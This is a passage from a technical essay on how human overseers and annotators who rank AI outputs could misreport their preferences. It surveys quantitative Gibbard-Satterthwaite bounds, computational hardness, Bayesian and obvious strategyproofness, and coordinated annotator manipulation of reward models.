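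where C is a positive constant. The number ε measures how far the rule is from being a dictatorship or having only two possible results. It is the smallest share of profiles at which the result would have to change to make the rule one of these. In the plurality example, the sum is 2/27, or about 0.07.

Their proof has the same structure as Gibbard's. If a random lie rarely benefits the overseer who tells it, the choice between A and B hardly depends on where overseers rank C. The rule then nearly satisfies Arrow's independence condition, so by a quantitative version of Arrow's theorem it is close to one of the excluded kinds.

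Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more outputs for neutral rules, meaning rules that treat all outputs alike. They prove that somebody can gain by lying in at least ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰) of all profiles. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the neutrality condition and obtained a bound for any number of outputs from three up:

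ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶).

Here ε is the distance from the nearest strategyproof rule. Dropping neutrality matters in practice because a system that blocks unsafe outputs doesn't treat all outputs alike. For some panels, such as six overseers judging five outputs, no neutral rule also treats all overseers alike.

The bounds show that the share of manipulable profiles can't shrink exponentially as overseers and outputs are added, provided ε doesn't shrink too, but they are of almost no use for assessing a particular panel. With five overseers, three outputs and ε = 0.1, the last formula gives a lower bound of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰ on that share. The original theorem guarantees at least one manipulable profile in 7,776, and the new bound doesn't exceed the one-profile guarantee until the panel has nearly 400 members. Mossel and Rácz say their bounds are not tight.

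Lies become rarer in large groups under some rules. Under plurality, a lone overseer can change the winner only if the leading outputs are within about a vote of each other. Friedgut and colleagues note that the share of profiles a single voter can manipulate is at most of order 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, so this bound falls to roughly a tenth when the group is 100 times as large.

All these results assume that every ranking is equally likely. No such theorem could hold for every distribution, because for any rule, some distributions produce only profiles where nobody gains by lying. Overseers who nearly all agree that an answer is bad would have fewer chances to manipulate than the bounds suggest, and an evenly divided panel might have more.

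### Lies that are hard to find

The number of possible lies grows from five when an overseer ranks three outputs to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ when they rank 20. In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that the difficulty of finding a profitable lie could protect a voting rule from manipulation. They constructed a rule for which finding one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. Bartholdi and Orlin later proved the same for the single transferable vote, which is instant runoff when there is one winner.

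A rule like this is useful only if the developer can still compute the winner. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (Menton and Singh, 2018) surveys rules that make the winner easy to compute but are NP-hard for even a small group to manipulate.

NP-hardness describes only the worst cases as the number of outputs grows. When there are few outputs, an overseer can try every lie, and even when there are many, the typical case may be easy. Isaksson and colleagues show that if a random overseer in a random profile randomly reorders four neighboring outputs in their true ranking, the lie is profitable with probability at least ε²/(10⁹n⁴m³⁴). With 20 outputs there are fewer than 400 such reorderings, so an overseer who knows the other reports can test them all. Friedgut and colleagues point out that most voters might still be unable to find a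 profitable lie, but one successful liar can do a lot of damage, as the example about numbered lists showed.

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how hard eight voting rules are to manipulate. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network was given its own utilities and one other kind of information, such as which candidate would win each head-to-head vote. All other voters voted honestly.

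The Borda count was highly manipulable even with limited information. The networks had little success manipulating instant runoff, although a voter with full information could exploit it. The least manipulable rules were Minimax, which selects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, which ignores the narrowest win in each majority cycle. NP-hardness was a poor guide to how well a rule resisted manipulation in practice. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate, but networks learned to benefit from manipulating it under two of the three models used to generate preferences.

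Standard reward models rank outputs by Borda score, so they resemble one of the voting rules that the networks exploited most easily. The comparison is loose, because an annotator influences a trained model much less directly than a voter influences an election.

### Honesty that is best on average

Overseers who don't know the other reports have to judge a lie by its average effect. Suppose overseer i believes that everyone else's ranking is an independent draw from some distribution φ. A rule is truthful for a set of such beliefs if, for every φ in the set and every utility function uᵢ that fits i's true ranking,

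E[uᵢ(f(≻ᵢ, P₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[uᵢ(f(≻ᵢ′, P₋ᵢ))]

for every false ranking ≻ᵢ′, where E averages over the others' rankings.

Which rules qualify depends on the beliefs in the set. If it contains only the belief that all rankings are equally likely, a large class of rules qualifies, as Majumdar and Sen showed in 2004. The plurality example shows how a rule can qualify even though lying sometimes helps an overseer. In that example, the overseer with the ranking BCA is considering a vote for C.

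| Favorites of the other two | Probability | Winner if the overseer votes B | Winner if the overseer votes C | Effect of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2/9 | A | C | Gain |
| A and B | 2/9 | B | A | Loss |
| B and C | 2/9 | B | C | Loss |
| Both the same | 3/9 | Their favorite | Their favorite | None |

The lie hurts twice as often as it helps, so an overseer who knows nothing about the others should be honest.

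An overseer who knows a little more about the others' rankings may gain by misreporting. Suppose an overseer with the ranking CAB thinks that each of 100 others is equally likely to hold ABC or BAC. C has no chance, so the overseer votes for A instead of C. If a coin toss settles ties, this raises A's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 others, the gain is about 0.4 percentage points.

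If honesty has to be best for every φ, the impossibility applies again. A reasonable rule that treats overseers alike must then be at least close to a uniform random dictatorship, by the earlier results of McLennan and of Leung and colleagues.

Averaging achieves so little because it leads to the same condition that Gibbard derived for strategyproof random rules. By the earlier argument about swapping neighboring outputs, the average change in A's chance of winning when an overseer reports ACB instead of ABC must be zero for every φ. For a rule that treats overseers alike, this average is a polynomial in the probabilities that φ gives to the rankings, with one term for each possible tally of the others' reports. It can be zero for every φ only if every term is zero. This gives Gibbard's condition that the swap can't affect A's chance, whatever the others report.

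A weaker standard of truthfulness permits small gains from lying. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018) describes work by Birrell and Pass, who found good random voting rules under which no lie gains more than an amount of order 1/n, where n is the number of voters. But Gibbard's impossibility result still holds for random rules if the permitted gain shrinks faster than 1/n².

### Large groups with rough beliefs

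Leung and colleagues avoided the impossibility by assuming that people estimate in round numbers. An overseer might believe that 50 or 60 percent of the others favor A, but not 52.5 percent. Their rule, Repeated Plurality Elimination, works as follows.

1. Count first choices.
2. If one output leads all the others by more than a set margin, it wins.
3. Otherwise, eliminate every output that trails the leader by more than the margin, and count again using each overseer's favorite among those that remain.
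4. When no more outputs can be eliminated, the one with the most first choices wins.

The margin is of order √n, the typical size of random variation in the counts. Suppose there are 10,000 overseers and the margin is 500 votes. The overseer with the ranking CAB again thinks that the others are evenly split between ABC and BAC. Given that belief, the chance that A and B end up more than 500 votes apart is less than one in a million. C is therefore almost certain to be eliminated, after which the honest ballot CAB counts for A, as the lie would have.

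An overseer who expected B to trail A by exactly 500 votes could still hope to change which one is eliminated, but rounding beliefs rules out such an expectation. Leung and colleagues have in mind groups of more than 10,000 overseers, so if beliefs come in steps of 10 percentage points, the expected gap is either zero or at least 1,000 votes. Finer beliefs require more overseers.

This leaves a tiny possible gain from lying. They remove it by using, with tiny probability, a different rule under which every lie makes the overseer worse off in expectation. The randomized Borda count would work, since any false ranking shifts probability toward outputs the overseer likes less. This step also assumes that utilities come in discrete steps, so that the expected loss from a lie can't be arbitrarily small.

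The main rule isn't monotonic, because moving an output up in a ranking can change which other outputs survive and make that output lose. An overseer who knew the actual reports could therefore still gain by lying in some profiles.

### Lies that are not obvious

A still weaker standard rules out only the obvious lies described earlier, those that improve an overseer's best or worst possible result. Troyan and Morrill introduced it in 2020 for people who know how a rule works but nothing about what others will report. A rule that meets this standard is called not obviously manipulable.

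Arribillaga and Bonifacio give a simple test for rules that use only each overseer's favorite. A rule passes if, whenever an overseer can rule out an output with some report, every report that names another output as the favorite also rules it out. To pass when overseers may hold any preferences, a Moulin median rule must have its lowest extra vote at the bottom of the scale or one step above it, and its highest at the top or one step below.

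On the scale from 0 to 10 with five overseers, the ordinary median passes because its extra votes are 0, 0, 10 and 10. The rule that approximates the mean has extra votes of 2, 4, 6 and 8. It fails because an overseer who likes 0 best and 1 least can rule out 1 by reporting 2, while an honest report of 0 leaves 1 possible.

The standard is easy to meet. Any rule under which no single report can exclude an output passes, including the Borda count with five overseers and three outputs. If four overseers rank the same output first, that output gets at least 8 points and no rival can get more than 6, whatever the fifth overseer reports. Yet in the earlier Borda example, which also had five overseers and three outputs, one overseer gained by lying. That overseer needed only a good guess about the other four reports, which the standard assumes nobody has.

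### Honesty that people can recognize

Even a strategyproof rule works only if overseers understand that they can't gain by lying. In 2015, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stronger standard called obvious strategyproofness. It requires that, whenever a person has to act, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of lying at that point.

*Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016) illustrates obvious strategyproofness with an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. In a sealed-bid version, someone who values the item at 4 might bid 4 and get nothing, while a bid of 6 might win the item for free. Bidding 4 is still the best strategy, but comparing its worst case with the best case of bidding 6 doesn't show this. If the price instead rises on a clock, a bidder who drops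 out at 3 gets nothing, and staying in until the price reaches 4 can't leave them worse off. Experiments have found that people handle the two formats differently.

The standard thus applies to the procedure as well as its results. The usual revelation principle, which replaces any procedure with one in which everyone reports at once, no longer works. Bade and Gonczarowski prove a substitute in which people take turns and reveal their preferences gradually.

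Few voting rules meet the standard. Majority voting fails even with two options. If the first of three overseers votes for a refusal, the other two may outvote them, and if the first votes for a full answer, the other two may still choose the refusal. A rule that requires unanimity to depart from a default meets the standard, because the developer can ask the overseers one at a time and let any of them end the vote by choosing the default.

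The ordinary median fails for the same reason when there are three or more overseers. Selecting the lowest peak passes if the developer starts at 0 and raises the level one step at a time until an overseer stops it. An overseer who has a peak of 3 and plans to stop there can let level 1 go by without risk, since the result will then be 1, 2 or 3. Selecting the highest peak also passes if the developer starts at the top level and lowers it one step at a time.

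Bade and Gonczarowski show that, for single-peaked preferences, every obviously strategyproof rule that selects a unanimous favorite when there is one is a "dictatorship with safeguards against extremism", apart from some extra ways to settle a choice between neighboring levels. One overseer can choose any level in a central range but needs others' consent to go outside it. Suppose the range is 3 to 7, two colleagues can each block anything above 7, and the first overseer wants 10. If the colleagues' peaks are 8 and 9, the result is 8. If one colleague's peak is 4, the result is 7. *On obvious strategy-proofness and single-peakedness* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2020) characterizes the same rules by a condition on the fixed levels in the general median formula.

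If the central range is a single level, such as 5, and every colleague can block any move away from it, the first overseer has no special power. The rule is then the earlier median rule with all its extra votes at 5. A developer could use it for a default level of caution, but one person could prevent any change.

The two standards can rank rules in opposite orders. The lowest-peak rule is obviously strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked but obviously manipulable when overseers may hold any preferences. The ordinary median is neither obviously strategyproof in the first case nor obviously manipulable in the second. A developer therefore has reason to prefer the lowest-peak rule if they are confident that preferences are single-peaked but doubt that overseers will trust the rule, and the median if they doubt that preferences are single-peaked.

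### A few experts and thousands of annotators

None of these studies tested people who judge AI outputs, so applying them to overseers is a matter of inference.

The weaker standards probably offer little protection for a panel of five experts who know one another. Close results are common in small groups, each expert ranks few enough outputs to consider every possible lie, and colleagues can often guess each other's views. Menton and Singh describe a case from the Roman senate in about 105 CE, when senators were split between acquitting, banishing and executing the accused. Pliny the Younger led the group that favored acquittal, which was slightly larger than the others, and he persuaded the senate to hold a single three-way vote. The supporters of execution saw that acquittal might win and voted for banishment instead.

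For such a panel, a fully truthful rule is worth its restrictions when the question allows one, such as a majority vote between two answers or a median on an agreed scale. For choosing among several finished answers, Minimax and Split Cycle look better than the Borda count, based on the results of Holliday and colleagues.

The case for weaker standards is better with thousands of anonymous annotators, who know little about each other and whose individual reports rarely change the outcome. How likely an annotator should think her report is to change it depends on what she believes about the others. Suppose 10,000 others vote between two answers, so that her vote matters only if they tie. If she is certain that each of them will choose the first answer with probability 0.55, she should put the chance of a tie at about 10⁻²⁴. If she instead thinks that probability is equally likely to be anything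 from 0.45 to 0.65, she should put the chance at about 1 in 2,000.

Two features of real labeling complicate this. First, a dataset with thousands of annotators may have only three labels for each comparison, so each comparison is like a small election in which one vote can easily change the result. Second, each false label shifts a reward model's rewards slightly, even when the other labels are not nearly tied, so an annotator can gain a little by lying and loses nothing by trying.

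Coordinated misreporting is the larger problem. The frequency results and the guarantee for rough beliefs both concern one person lying alone. Min and colleagues estimated that a few hundred votes could raise a model's rank on Chatbot Arena. A company or political group that recruits that many annotators can predict their reports, so it has much of the knowledge that the weaker standards assume people lack.
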